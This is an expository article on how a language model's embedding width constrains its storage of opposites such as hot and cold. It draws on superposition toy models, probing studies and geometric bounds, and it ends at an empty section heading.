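# Embedding dimension and the representation of opposites in language models

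## Embeddings, width and what counts as an opposite

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. It calculates with numbers, so it first converts each word or word fragment in its vocabulary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The length of that list is the model's width, or embedding dimension, d. The designers choose d before training, and every embedding in the model has that length. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) tabulates 45 open models, of which the narrowest is Gemma 3 270M, with d = 640, and the widest is Llama 3.1 405B, with d = 16,384.

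Every difference in meaning that the model tracks at one point in a text has to fit into those d numbers. Hot must stay apart from cold, temperature from price, and so on for thousands of other properties, many of which matter in the same sentence. Whether a given width has room for all this depends partly on geometry and partly on what one means by "opposite" and "apart".

### From a token to a prediction

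A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its embedding table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. The model looks up the row for each token, and that row is the same wherever the token occurs.

The layers add context. Each layer computes a new list of d numbers from the current token and the ones before it, and adds that list to a running total called the residual stream. The value of the residual stream at any one point is the model's state. In an invented example with d = 2, suppose the first number stands for temperature and the second for illness. The embedding of "cold" might be (−1, 0). In "she caught a cold", a layer could add (1, 2), making the state (0, 2), which represents illness but not temperature. The width stays the same through all the layers, so information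 about the context has to share the same d numbers with information from the embedding.

After the last layer, the model scores every token as a candidate for the next word, using a second table, the unembedding, which holds one output vector per token. A token's score is the dot product of the final state and its output vector, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the text so far is "The soup is too", the final state is (1, 2), and the output vectors are (1, 1) for hot, (−1, 1) for cold and (0, −1) for Tuesday. Hot scores 1×1 + 2×1 = 3, cold scores 1 and Tuesday scores −2.

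A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(score i) / Σ exp(score j)

Here the three powers are about 20.1, 2.7 and 0.14, which gives hot 87.6%, cold 11.8% and Tuesday 0.6%. If the state were (−1, 2) instead, hot and cold would swap probabilities and Tuesday would stay at 0.6%. The sign of the first number determines which opposite is more likely, while the second number keeps both more likely than Tuesday, which does not fit the sentence.

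### Directions that share a space

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine, which depends only on direction. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, such as (1, 0) and (3, 0), −1 for vectors that point in exactly opposite ways, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and 0 for vectors that are orthogonal (at right angles), such as (1, 0) and (0, 1).

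In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) represent words by how often they occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The vectors are (442, 8, 2) for cherry, (5, 1683, 1670) for digital and (5, 3982, 3325) for information. The cosine of information with digital is 0.996, and with cherry it is 0.018. Counts are never negative, so cosines between such vectors cannot fall below 0. The embeddings that a model learns can have negative entries, so their cosines can be as low as −1.

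The vectors so far have stood for whole words. A feature is finer than a word vector. It is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "is about temperature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the picture that most later work on width assumes. Each feature has a feature direction, a vector w of length 1. The model multiplies w by the strength x of the feature and adds the result to the state, so several features together give x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … . This is a hypothesis about trained models, but a natural one, because a layer starts by taking dot products and can therefore pick out a feature stored as a direction in a single step.

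Suppose temperature has the direction (1, 0) and price has the direction (0, 1). A text with temperature 3 and price 2 then has the state (3, 2), and its dot products with the two directions are exactly 3 and 2. If the price direction is instead (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, a text with temperature 3 that never mentions price has the state (3, 0), but its dot product with the price direction is 1.8. This false signal is called interference, and its size is the strength of the active feature times the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

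A model could avoid interference by keeping all its feature directions orthogonal, but d dimensions have room for only d such directions. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, while keeping the features recoverable. For example, three features fit into two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the others unchanged, turns these into (1, 0, 0), the correct feature strengths.

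The trick depends on sparsity, meaning that the number of features active in any one input, k, is small. With k = 1, the code above recovers the active feature exactly. With k = 2, if the first two features are active at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the ReLU both active features come back at half strength. With k = 3 and all features at strength 1, the directions cancel, the state is (0, 0), and no feature is recovered.

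Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements by itself. Their small network had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions, with a ReLU at the end. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time (an average k of 1), it kept four, in two exactly opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

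### Opposite, unrelated, dissimilar

Hot and cold are opposites. Soup that is hot is not cold, so one number could represent both properties, positive for hot and negative for cold.

Temperature and price are unrelated properties. Soup can be hot and cheap, cold and expensive, or any other combination, and a model that used one number for both could not represent some of these combinations.

"Hot" and "Tuesday" are dissimilar but not opposites, because they lie on no common scale. Nobody needs a model to choose between them when describing something.

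These relations are easy to confuse because "orthogonal" and "far apart" seem to describe them all. Orthogonality between temperature and price is a relation between two feature directions, whereas a cosine of 0 between the embeddings of hot and Tuesday is a relation between two whole words, each with many features. That cosine does not determine the angles between the features' directions. Ordinary speakers easily distinguish contrast from mere difference. Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013) note in *Computing Lexical Contrast* that most people see more contrast between hot and cold than between cold and lukewarm, and more between cold and lukewarm than between penguin and clown.

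They take their account of opposites from the linguist D. A. Cruse, who observed that opposites tend to share many properties and differ noticeably along one dimension of meaning. A giant and a dwarf, for example, are both living beings that eat, walk and think, but they differ in height. Cruse uses "dimension" to mean a scale of meaning, whereas the d dimensions of an embedding are positions in a list of numbers. A single scale of meaning may run along a direction that uses every position in the list.

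Linguists also distinguish kinds of opposite, of which three matter most for the code a model would need:

- Gradable opposites, such as long and short, mark regions of a scale with a middle ground between them.
- Complementary opposites, such as dead and alive, leave no middle: whatever is not one is the other.
- Converse opposites, such as buy and sell, describe one event from two sides. If Ann sells Bob a car, Bob buys a car from Ann, and both words are true at once.

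A signed number works well for a gradable pair, and for a complementary pair the sign alone is enough. It does not suit a converse pair, because the model has to represent who plays which role. Hot and cold usually count as gradable, though Mohammad and colleagues class them as "disjoint" opposites because an object at room temperature is neither. Under either label, there is a middle value to store.

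People do not fully agree on which word pairs are opposites. Mohammad's team asked online annotators, about eight per pair, to judge 1,556 word pairs from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. On average, 92% of annotators agreed with the majority on whether a pair had any contrast in meaning, 78% on whether the two words were opposites, and 72% on whether they stood at two ends of a dimension. So any list of contrasts that a model must represent involves some judgement.

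The length of the list depends even more on whether one counts word pairs or contrasts. The same researchers generated a lexicon of 6.3 million contrasting word pairs using a thesaurus that groups words into categories. About 3.5 million of these came from at most 811 pairs of neighbouring categories, and a manual check found that only 209 of the 811 really contrasted. Several word pairs can also express the same contrast. For example, tropical and freezing, hot and cold, and warm and chilly all lie on one temperature scale. Anyone who estimates the necessary width by counting antonyms in a dictionary will therefore greatly overestimate it.

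### Why opposites end up close together

Embeddings are learned from text and rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Opposites are an awkward case because they often appear with the same surrounding words. Soup, weather and water, for example, can all be hot or cold.

Mohammad and colleagues took 1,358 highly contrasting word pairs and replaced one word of each to make a matching synonym pair and a matching random pair. They then scored how similar the contexts of the two words in each pair were in a large corpus of British English. Contrasting pairs averaged 0.064, slightly higher than synonyms at 0.056, while random pairs averaged 0.036. However, the spread within each group was about as large as the averages, so the score could not be used to classify an individual pair.

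Older methods such as word2vec give similar vectors to words with overlapping contexts. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, word2vec starts from random vectors and shifts each word's vector towards those of the words that occur near it. Hot and cold occur near many of the same words, so training moves their vectors towards the same place. These embeddings are static, meaning that each word has one vector for all contexts, and opposites look like near-synonyms in them.

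An experiment in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* suggests that a shortage of dimensions is not what makes antonyms hard to tell from synonyms. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) trained 500-dimensional vectors on about 14.5 billion tokens and tested how well cosine similarity separated the two, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard training reached 0.64 for adjectives. Training that also used dictionary lists of synonyms and antonyms reached 0.90 with the same number of dimensions, which is decent evidence that 500 dimensions were enough to represent the distinction. Those lists may well have included many of the test pairs, so the gain is poor evidence about what a model can learn from text.

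Cosine similarity does not capture everything that standard word vectors encode about opposites. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) demonstrated that word2vec, GloVe and FastText vectors contain information that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms, and Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, points out that the map that extracts this information is strongly non-linear. This fits an old finding by the psychologists Charles and Miller, who removed an adjective from a sentence, asked people for the missing word, and found that most did not confuse it with its opposite. Opposites appear in heavily overlapping but not identical contexts.

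In later models, the state for a word depends on the sentence around it, and researchers can test that state with a probe, a readout trained to recover one particular property. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) compared cosines with linear probes, which use only dot products, in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Beyond the embedding layer, synonym pairs and antonym pairs had almost the same cosine similarity, so cosine was nearly useless for telling them apart. The probes sorted word pairs into five classes (synonym, antonym, more general, more specific, unrelated) and were tested on words that had not appeared in training. At the best layer, they correctly classified 68% of antonym pairs in Pythia, 73% in GPT-2 and 98% in Llama.

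Those figures don't isolate the effect of width, because Llama is not only wider than the other two models but also deeper, and it had far more training. The probe also classified the relation between two words in the same prompt, which is a different task from detecting whether a soup is hot or cold. The comparison does show that a linear probe can identify opposites almost perfectly even when their cosine similarity is high. The cosine mostly reflects what the two words have in common.

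Whether a given width is enough for opposites therefore depends on which contrasts the embedding must represent, how many are active at once, which readout must recover them, and how large an error ε is tolerable. In the example of three features in two dimensions, d = 2 is enough when one feature is active and a ReLU follows the dot product, since the error is 0. Without the ReLU, the same three directions give errors of 0.5. With two features active, even the ReLU readout loses half of each feature's value, so the code fails if the largest tolerable error is 0.1.

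## Storing one pair of opposites

A model can store a contrast such as hot and cold as one signed number along a single direction, called a signed axis, which takes up one dimension. It can also give each pole its own direction, at right angles to the other, which takes up two dimensions. For a thousand contrasts that don't overlap, the second method uses 1,000 more dimensions than the first, about a quarter of the width of Llama 2 7B.

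Storing hot and cold on a single axis loses nothing if the later layers use only a temperature, on a scale from −1 for freezing to 1 for boiling. The dot product of the state with the axis is then the temperature, so a linear readout recovers it exactly. Recovery is harder if hot and cold are two features that can each be active whether or not the other is. On a single axis they form an antipodal pair, meaning they are stored in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1.

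### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate how well an antipodal pair works. In their example, each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. An active feature has the value 1 and an inactive one has the value 0. If the features are hot and cold, the state is a single number, h = hot − cold. The ReLU readout estimates hot as ReLU(h) and cold as ReLU(−h). The linear readout can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. With p = 0.1, there are four cases:

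| Active | Probability | State h | ReLU readout (hot, cold) | Best linear readout (hot, cold) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 81% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Hot only | 9% | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, −0.4 |
| Cold only | 9% | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.4, 0.6 |
| Both | 1% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The ReLU readout fails only when both features are active, and then it misses both. Its mean squared error is therefore p² = 0.01 for each feature. To judge whether that is small, one can compare it with the feature's variance, which is p(1 − p) = 0.09. The result is R², the share of the variance that the readout explains. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the readout does no better than guessing the feature's average every time. For the ReLU readout,

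R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This comes to 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. An R² of at least 0.95 requires features that are active in at most 4.8% of inputs.

The best linear readout has an R² of exactly 1/2, however rare the features are. Hot and cold contribute equally to the variation in h, and a linear rule can't separate their contributions. Its best estimate of hot is p + h/2, which correctly rises by half a unit when hot appears but also falls by half a unit when cold appears. However, h still contains the information, since the nonlinear threshold rule "hot if h is above 0.5" is right in 99% of cases at p = 0.1. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is absent.

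A one-dimensional model could instead store only hot and always read cold as 0. Hot then has no error and cold has an error of p, so the total is 0.1, compared with 2p² = 0.02 for the antipodal pair. Sharing the axis is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because a model that drops cold could output cold's average value, p, instead of 0. That reduces the error to p(1 − p) = 0.09, and sharing is then better only when p is below 1/3. With the linear readout, the antipodal pair also has a total error of p(1 − p), so sharing doesn't reduce the error.

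Independence is a pessimistic assumption for opposites, since hot soup is usually not cold. If the two features are never active together, the last row of the table no longer applies and the ReLU readout is exact for any p. The linear readout's R² also rises to 1/(2(1 − p)), which is only 0.56 at p = 0.1 but reaches 1 at p = 1/2, when one of the two features is always active. Even a linear readout can therefore recover a complementary pair such as dead and alive from one axis without loss, as long as the text is always about something that is one or the other.

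### When both poles are active

Dark chocolate can be bitter and sweet at once. If sweet is +1 and bitter is −1, "bittersweet" gives a state of 0, which is also the state for food that is neither. No readout can distinguish the two cases, because their states are identical. Intermediate strengths cause a similar problem, since sweet at 0.8 with bitter at 0.3 gives 0.5, the same as sweet alone at 0.5.

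For gradable opposites, such as hot and cold, a representation must also include the midpoint of the scale. On a temperature axis, lukewarm soup has the value 0, and soup whose temperature the text never mentions has the same value. A hot pudding served with cold ice cream also has the value 0 if one state has to describe the whole dish.

Adding a second dimension gives bittersweet and a taste that is neither sweet nor bitter different points. With sweet along (1, 0) and bitter along (0, 1), bittersweet is (1, 1) and a taste that is neither is (0, 0). Two dot products recover every combination exactly, so the linear R² rises from 1/2 to 1.

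The same two dimensions can also be described by a difference, sweet minus bitter, and a total, sweet plus bitter. The signed axis already stored the difference. The total adds a measure of how strongly the text invokes the contrast. It is 2 for bittersweet and 0 for something that is neither, while the difference is 0 for both. A model may already have part of this information in another feature. If it has a feature for "is about temperature", that feature separates lukewarm soup from soup of unknown temperature, and the contrast itself needs only its signed axis. The feature would not separate lukewarm soup from the pudding with ice cream unless it were stronger for one than for the other.

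### Why the word vectors still look alike

Whole-word vectors are hardly ever exact opposites, although two features can be. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports the cosines between pairs of token embeddings in several models. They average 0.12 in T5-large and 0.32 in RoBERTa-large, both with d = 1,024, and values near −1 appear to be "unheard of".

A toy calculation shows why a signed axis is compatible with this. Luisto starts from a stricter version of Cruse's observation, the linguist M. Lynne Murphy's definition of antonyms as sharing all contextually relevant properties except one. Suppose every word has K properties, each with the value +1 or −1, and each property has its own orthogonal direction. Hot and cold agree on K − 1 properties and disagree on one. Their dot product is (K − 1) − 1 = K − 2, and each vector has length √K, so

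cosine = (K − 2)/K = 1 − 2/K

The cosine is 0.8 with ten properties, 0 with two, and −1 with only one. So the more properties two opposites share, the more similar their vectors are, even though the two words have opposite signs for temperature.

The properties need not be equally important. Write hot as s + a and cold as s − a, where s is everything the words share and a is the signed part, orthogonal to s. Then

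cosine = (|s|² − |a|²) / (|s|² + |a|²)

where |s| and |a| are lengths. The formula for K properties is the special case |s|² = K − 1 and |a|² = 1. The separate directions for sweet and bitter are another special case, with |s| = |a| and a cosine of 0. Run backwards, the formula shows how much of a word vector is devoted to the contrast: the signed part makes up (1 − cosine)/2 of the squared length. Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, report a cosine of about 0.5 between love and hate in vectors from word2vec. If this simple picture is right, a quarter of the squared length distinguishes love from hate and three quarters is common to both.

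This picture also implies that no single direction represents oppositeness in general, because hot and cold differ along temperature, while rich and poor differ along wealth. Luisto's results fit this. He took the difference between the vectors of two words and tried to classify the pair as antonyms or synonyms, using test words that had not appeared in training. Across five embedding models, logistic regression, a linear method, was right 47% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. A small neural network was right 64% to 85% of the time. Part of the linear method's failure is probably due to the arbitrary order of the words in each pair. Hot minus cold points the opposite way from cold minus hot, so a linear rule that accepts one will tend to reject the other.

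If the similarity comes from a shared part, subtracting that part should reveal the opposition. Naito and colleagues subtract the average vector of a category of words, weighted by how often each word occurs. They derive that the vector of a word's opposite, relative to that category, is then approximately the word's own vector multiplied by −q/(1 − q), where q is the word's share of all occurrences in the category. This can only be informative for categories of more than two words, because any two vectors lie on opposite sides of their average, even if the words are unrelated.

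Their example of a larger category is the numbers. In a two-dimensional plot of GloVe vectors, 1 and 9 lie on opposite sides of the average of 1 to 9. When the category also includes −9 to −1, 1 and 9 lie on the same side of the average and the negative numbers lie on the other. One plot is weak evidence, but it illustrates that the shared part depends on the comparison, which the toy calculation leaves out. As Naito and colleagues point out, the opposite of mother is father when the comparison is between parents, but daughter when it is between parent and child. Mother has a value on a signed gender axis and another on a signed generation axis. When the contrast is gender, the generation value belongs to the shared part, and vice versa.

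### What small networks learn

The codes described so far were designed by hand, but the small networks of Elhage and colleagues show which ones emerge from training. In their synthetic data, each feature is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network reconstructs each feature by taking a dot product, adding a constant called a bias, and applying a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

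With two features and d = 1, the network has three natural options: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both as an antipodal pair. Elhage and colleagues fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied that of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were active from always to 1% of the time. They trained ten networks for each setting. The preferred option changed abruptly, as a separate calculation of the losses had predicted, and antipodal pairs appeared only when the features were sparse.

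The threshold for sharing an axis depends on how important each feature is. Suppose that, for the same pair of 0-or-1 features, errors on hot count fully and errors on cold count with a weight I of at most 1. Storing only hot and guessing the average for cold gives an expected error of I × p(1 − p). Sharing the axis gives (1 + I)p², because every collision loses both features. Sharing is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + 2I). This threshold is 1/3 for I = 1, as before, but only 1/12, or about 8%, for I = 0.1, so a minor feature should share an important feature's axis only if the two rarely collide.

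A larger network, with 20 features in five dimensions, went through the same stages as the network with five features in two dimensions. As the data became sparser, antipodal pairs formed first among the less important features and later among the most important ones too. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed close to 1 or to 1/2, the value for antipodal pairs, over wide ranges of sparsity. When the data was sparser still, groups of three or more features shared a few dimensions.

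How often a feature occurs can determine whether a model stores it. In one experiment, five equally important features, each active in 5% of inputs, formed a pentagon in two dimensions. When one feature became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two antipodal pairs and left out the rare feature.

Opposite directions work well because the ReLU removes negative interference. When a single feature is active, a cosine of −1 produces no error, while a cosine of 0.3 produces an error unless a negative bias cancels it. Without a ReLU, the penalty grows with the square of the cosine, so −1 is as bad as +1. A linear network of this kind never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. The antipodal result seems robust, since *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports pairs with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999 in a newly trained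 toy model.

These experiments mostly used independent features, but opposites are not independent. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks on two pairs of features in two dimensions, with at most one member of each pair active at a time. The networks stored the members of each pair in opposite directions. This is the best evidence from the toy models that a signed axis is the natural way to encode mutually exclusive opposites when dimensions are scarce.

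The networks arranged features differently when they always occurred together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the networks placed the members of each pair at right angles. With three pairs there was no room for that, and the members of each pair ended up side by side. When the features were also active often, the network merged the two members of a pair, a and b, by keeping their sum, (a + b)/√2, and discarding their difference, (a − b)/√2. No pairs merged when the features were active in less than about 5% of inputs, and all three merged when they were active in more than about 25%.

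Converse opposites such as buy and sell always occur together and differ only in who takes which role. A network that merged the two roles into one feature for "Ann buys or sells" could represent that a sale took place but not which side Ann was on. Converse pairs therefore risk losing their contrast under the same conditions in which a single axis works well for gradable pairs.

### When overlap helps

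The toy data of 2022 had simple correlations at most. Real text has many words that tend to appear together in the same passages, and this changes what overlap does. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, first demonstrated the effect with 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle like the months, so that neighbours were often active together. They trained the same kind of ReLU network at different widths:

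- Below d = 6, the feature directions formed a circle, with neighbouring features close together.
- From d = 6 to d = 10, the network used antipodal pairs. Six dimensions are just enough to store 12 features in this way.
- At d = 12, every feature had its own orthogonal direction.

The data were the same throughout, so width alone determined whether a feature had an exact opposite.

They then used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. After removing common function words, they took the 10,000 most frequent remaining words and treated the presence of each as a feature. Each of the 1,621,198 training samples recorded which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network had to compress this list into d numbers and reconstruct it.

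Here, a word's neighbours often helped the network recover it. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it with a strength of 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" overlap with "Christmas" and added to its signal, which improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". When the related words appeared without it, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. The network depended even more on context to reconstruct "Beatles", with an R² above 0.5 in ordinary samples but near 0 when the name appeared alone.

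Overlapping features can sometimes be recovered without a ReLU. At d = 1,000, no month was orthogonal to any other, yet a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The antipodal pair had a limit of 1/2 because two independent features were stored in one number. The months have more dimensions available, and their correlations with other words make some of the overlap useful.

Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if its R² was at least 0.5. In a network with d = 800, a linear readout recovered only the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a non-linear readout. Neither readout recovered the remaining 5,405 words.

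Training methods affect which solution a network learns. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights, which should favour the solution with the smaller total squared length. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about n, or 10,000 for this vocabulary. If correlated words share a few main patterns of co-occurrence, the total can be as low as d, or 800. Consistent with this, clusters of related words were clear at d = 200, faded by d = 800, and reappeared at d = 800 with weight decay.

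Prieto and colleagues did not test antonyms separately, but their results suggest that a network can store the same contrast in different ways. The words "hot" and "cold" often occur in the same passage, so a network that records which words are present can benefit from storing them close together. The claims "this soup is hot" and "this soup is cold" are rarely both true, so putting them on opposite sides can help a network that tracks the state of the soup. The toy results of 2022 and the word results of 2026 are compatible because they describe features with different patterns of co-occurrence. Neither study predicts exactly where a large language model will place a particular pair. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain when overlap helps and when the network filters it out.

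They also trained a network on a task with real opposites, the compass directions. Given two of the 1,000 most populous US cities, it had to output which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so correlations between cities could not explain the geometry. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions in the network's representation that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. The network had stored north and south as the two ends of one signed scale and east and west as the ends of another, and it depended on those scales to answer.

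## Counting dimensions when meanings must not overlap

Orthogonal feature directions avoid interference, but a d-dimensional embedding space can contain at most d of them. To see why, suppose that n nonzero directions are mutually orthogonal and that some weighted sum of them, c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ, is zero. The dot product of this sum with w₁ is c₁|w₁|², because all the other terms vanish, so c₁ must be 0. The same argument shows that every other weight is 0. The directions are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent directions.

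If each contrast has its own signed axis, a d-dimensional space has room for d independent contrasts. Two axes, one for temperature and one for price, distinguish four kinds of soup. Each further axis doubles the number, so d axes give 2ᵈ combinations of poles, or 1,024 for ten axes. Gemma 3 270M has 640 dimensions and therefore room for only 640 independent contrasts, but their poles can be combined in about 10¹⁹² ways.

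Using axes that aren't perpendicular doesn't raise the limit. Temperature along (1, 0) and price along (0.6, 0.8) overlap, but a linear readout can separate them by taking dot products with (1, −0.75) for temperature and (0, 1.25) for price. A text with temperature 3 and no price has the state (3, 0), and its dot products with these vectors are 3 and 0. This method works for any d directions as long as none is a linear combination of the others.

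A state with d dimensions cannot represent every combination of d + 1 contrasts, even if the linear readouts only have to get each sign right. Any d + 1 readout vectors in d dimensions have a weighted sum c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … that equals zero, with at least one nonzero weight. Take a text in which each contrast with a nonzero weight has the same sign as that weight. If every readout were right, every nonzero term cᵢ(uᵢ · h) would be positive for the state h, yet the terms must add up to zero. So at least one combination of poles cannot be represented. The argument assumes that all combinations can occur, and contrasts that constrain one another may need fewer dimensions.

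### Words with several opposites

A direction has only one exact opposite. If "bad" and "evil" both have a cosine of −1 with "good", they point in the same direction, so direction can't distinguish them. Near-opposites have only slightly more room to differ. If both words have a cosine of −0.9 with "good", each lies within 26 degrees of the exact opposite of "good", so they are at most 52 degrees apart and their cosine with each other is at least 0.62. A model can still separate "bad" from "evil" along other axes, but the more it separates them, the less opposite to "good" the full vectors become.

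What if every word in a group has to oppose every other? At most d + 1 vectors can have strictly negative dot products with one another. The proof removes one vector and one dimension at a time. Pick a vector v and subtract from each of the others the part that lies along v. For two of these, a and b, the dot product changes from a · b to

a · b − (a · v)(b · v)/|v|²

Both a · v and b · v are negative, so the subtracted term is positive and the result is still negative. The remaining vectors therefore oppose one another in d − 1 dimensions. After d − 1 such steps, one dimension is left, which can hold only two opposing vectors, one positive and one negative, for a total of d + 1.

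The corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three, reach this limit. In d dimensions, the cosine between the vectors from the centre to any two corners is −1/d. At d = 4,096 that is about −0.00024, so the vectors are barely opposed.

If right angles are also allowed, the limit rises to 2d. The same proof applies, except that subtracting the part along v can also reduce one other vector to zero, the one pointing exactly opposite v, so each step removes at most two vectors. The two ends of every axis reach this limit and form a cross-polytope (an octahedron in three dimensions). So d antipodal pairs give the largest possible number of features when no two may have a positive cosine. A ReLU readout that uses each feature's own direction and no bias can also handle at most 2d features without false signals when one is active at a time.

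Stronger mutual opposition has a limit that doesn't depend on width. Suppose n unit vectors all have pairwise cosines of −c or lower. The squared length of their sum consists of n terms equal to 1 and n(n − 1) cosines, and it can't be negative, so

0 ≤ |w₁ + … + wₙ|² ≤ n − n(n − 1)c

Dividing by n and rearranging gives n ≤ 1 + 1/c. With c = 0.5, at most three directions can oppose one another, whether d is 2 or 16,384. With c = 0.1, at most 11 can, and fitting all 11 requires ten dimensions.

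The same sum shows that the average cosine among n unit vectors is never below −1/(n − 1). For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this bound is about −0.00003. Token embeddings therefore can't be opposed on average, and strong opposition is possible only within small groups.

### Three poles in a plane

Solid, liquid and gas can be stored as three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. Their pairwise cosines are then −0.5, which exactly meets the limit for c = 0.5. Ice floating in water activates both solid and liquid, and the sum of their vectors has dot products of 0.5 with solid, 0.5 with liquid and −1 with gas. A plain ReLU readout therefore recovers solid and liquid at only half strength.

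A readout that compares the three dot products does better. Subtracting the smallest from all three gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and multiplying by 2/3 gives the correct strengths, 1, 1 and 0. Each dot product equals 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the total strength of all three features, so the subtraction cancels the total and leaves 1.5 times the difference between each strength and the weakest one. The result is exact if at least one feature is absent, because the weakest strength is then zero.

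If all three are active, the readout loses the amount they have in common. Strengths of 1, 0.7 and 0.2 are read as 0.8, 0.5 and 0. When all three are equally strong, they cancel out, and no readout can distinguish the text from one that mentions no state of matter. A third dimension would prevent this by storing the common amount.

Larger simplexes also fit d + 1 features into d dimensions and lose any amount common to all the features. This always saves one dimension, so the relative saving shrinks as the group grows. An antipodal pair saves half the dimensions, a triple saves a third, and a group of 100 saves 1%.

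Training can favour mutual opposition even when more dimensions are available. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) studied networks that classify graphs (sets of points joined by links). Some of these networks classified accurately while using fewer dimensions than the number of features they had learned. The researchers attribute this partly to a training loss that favours obtuse angles between class directions and so discourages the use of new dimensions. In another experiment, four features had 16 dimensions available, enough for all four to be orthogonal, yet in 88% of runs with one common design at least two had an absolute cosine above 0.9.

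### Tables of like and unlike

A coarser requirement is that the vectors reproduce a table of pluses and minuses showing which things go together. Each row and each column gets a vector, and the dot product of a row's vector and a column's vector must be positive where the table has a plus and negative where it has a minus. The smallest dimension d for which this is possible is the table's sign-rank. The row vectors may differ from the column vectors. Only the sign of the dot product matters, so 0.0001 is as good as 1.

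Here is a table in which each state of matter goes only with itself:

| | Solid | Liquid | Gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solid | + | − | − |
| Liquid | − | + | − |
| Gas | − | − | + |

One dimension is too few. Each vector would be a single number, so any two rows would have to be identical or exact opposites, and the first two rows are neither. The directions at 120 degrees give dot products of 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, so two dimensions are enough and the sign-rank is 2.

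Adding plasma as a fourth state raises the minimum number of dimensions to 3. In a plane, the line through the origin perpendicular to each row vector would have to separate one column vector from the other three. Call the columns A, B, C and D in order of angle. To separate B, the angle from A through B to C must exceed 180 degrees. To separate D, so must the angle from C through D back to A. These two angles make up a full turn, so they can't both exceed 180 degrees.

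Three dimensions are then enough for any number of items. Each item has its own angle θ, with the column vector (cos θ, sin θ, 1) and the row vector (cos θ, sin θ, −t). The dot product of row i and column j is cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − t. If t is just below 1, this is positive only when i = j. With 360 items one degree apart, t must lie between 0.99985 and 1, and a match scores only 0.00015 higher than the nearest mismatch.

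Tables without such a simple pattern need far more dimensions. In a Hadamard table, any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Jürgen Forster proved in 2002 that an N by N Hadamard table needs at least √N dimensions. Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl showed in 1985 that almost all N by N tables need at least N/32 dimensions, and that slightly more than N/2 always suffice. The lower bound holds because there are 2 to the power N² tables, and 2N vectors of d numbers each can't produce that many sign patterns unless d grows in proportion to N. For 32,000 words, a Hadamard table would need at least 179 dimensions and a typical random table at least 1,000.

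### From sign-rank to search

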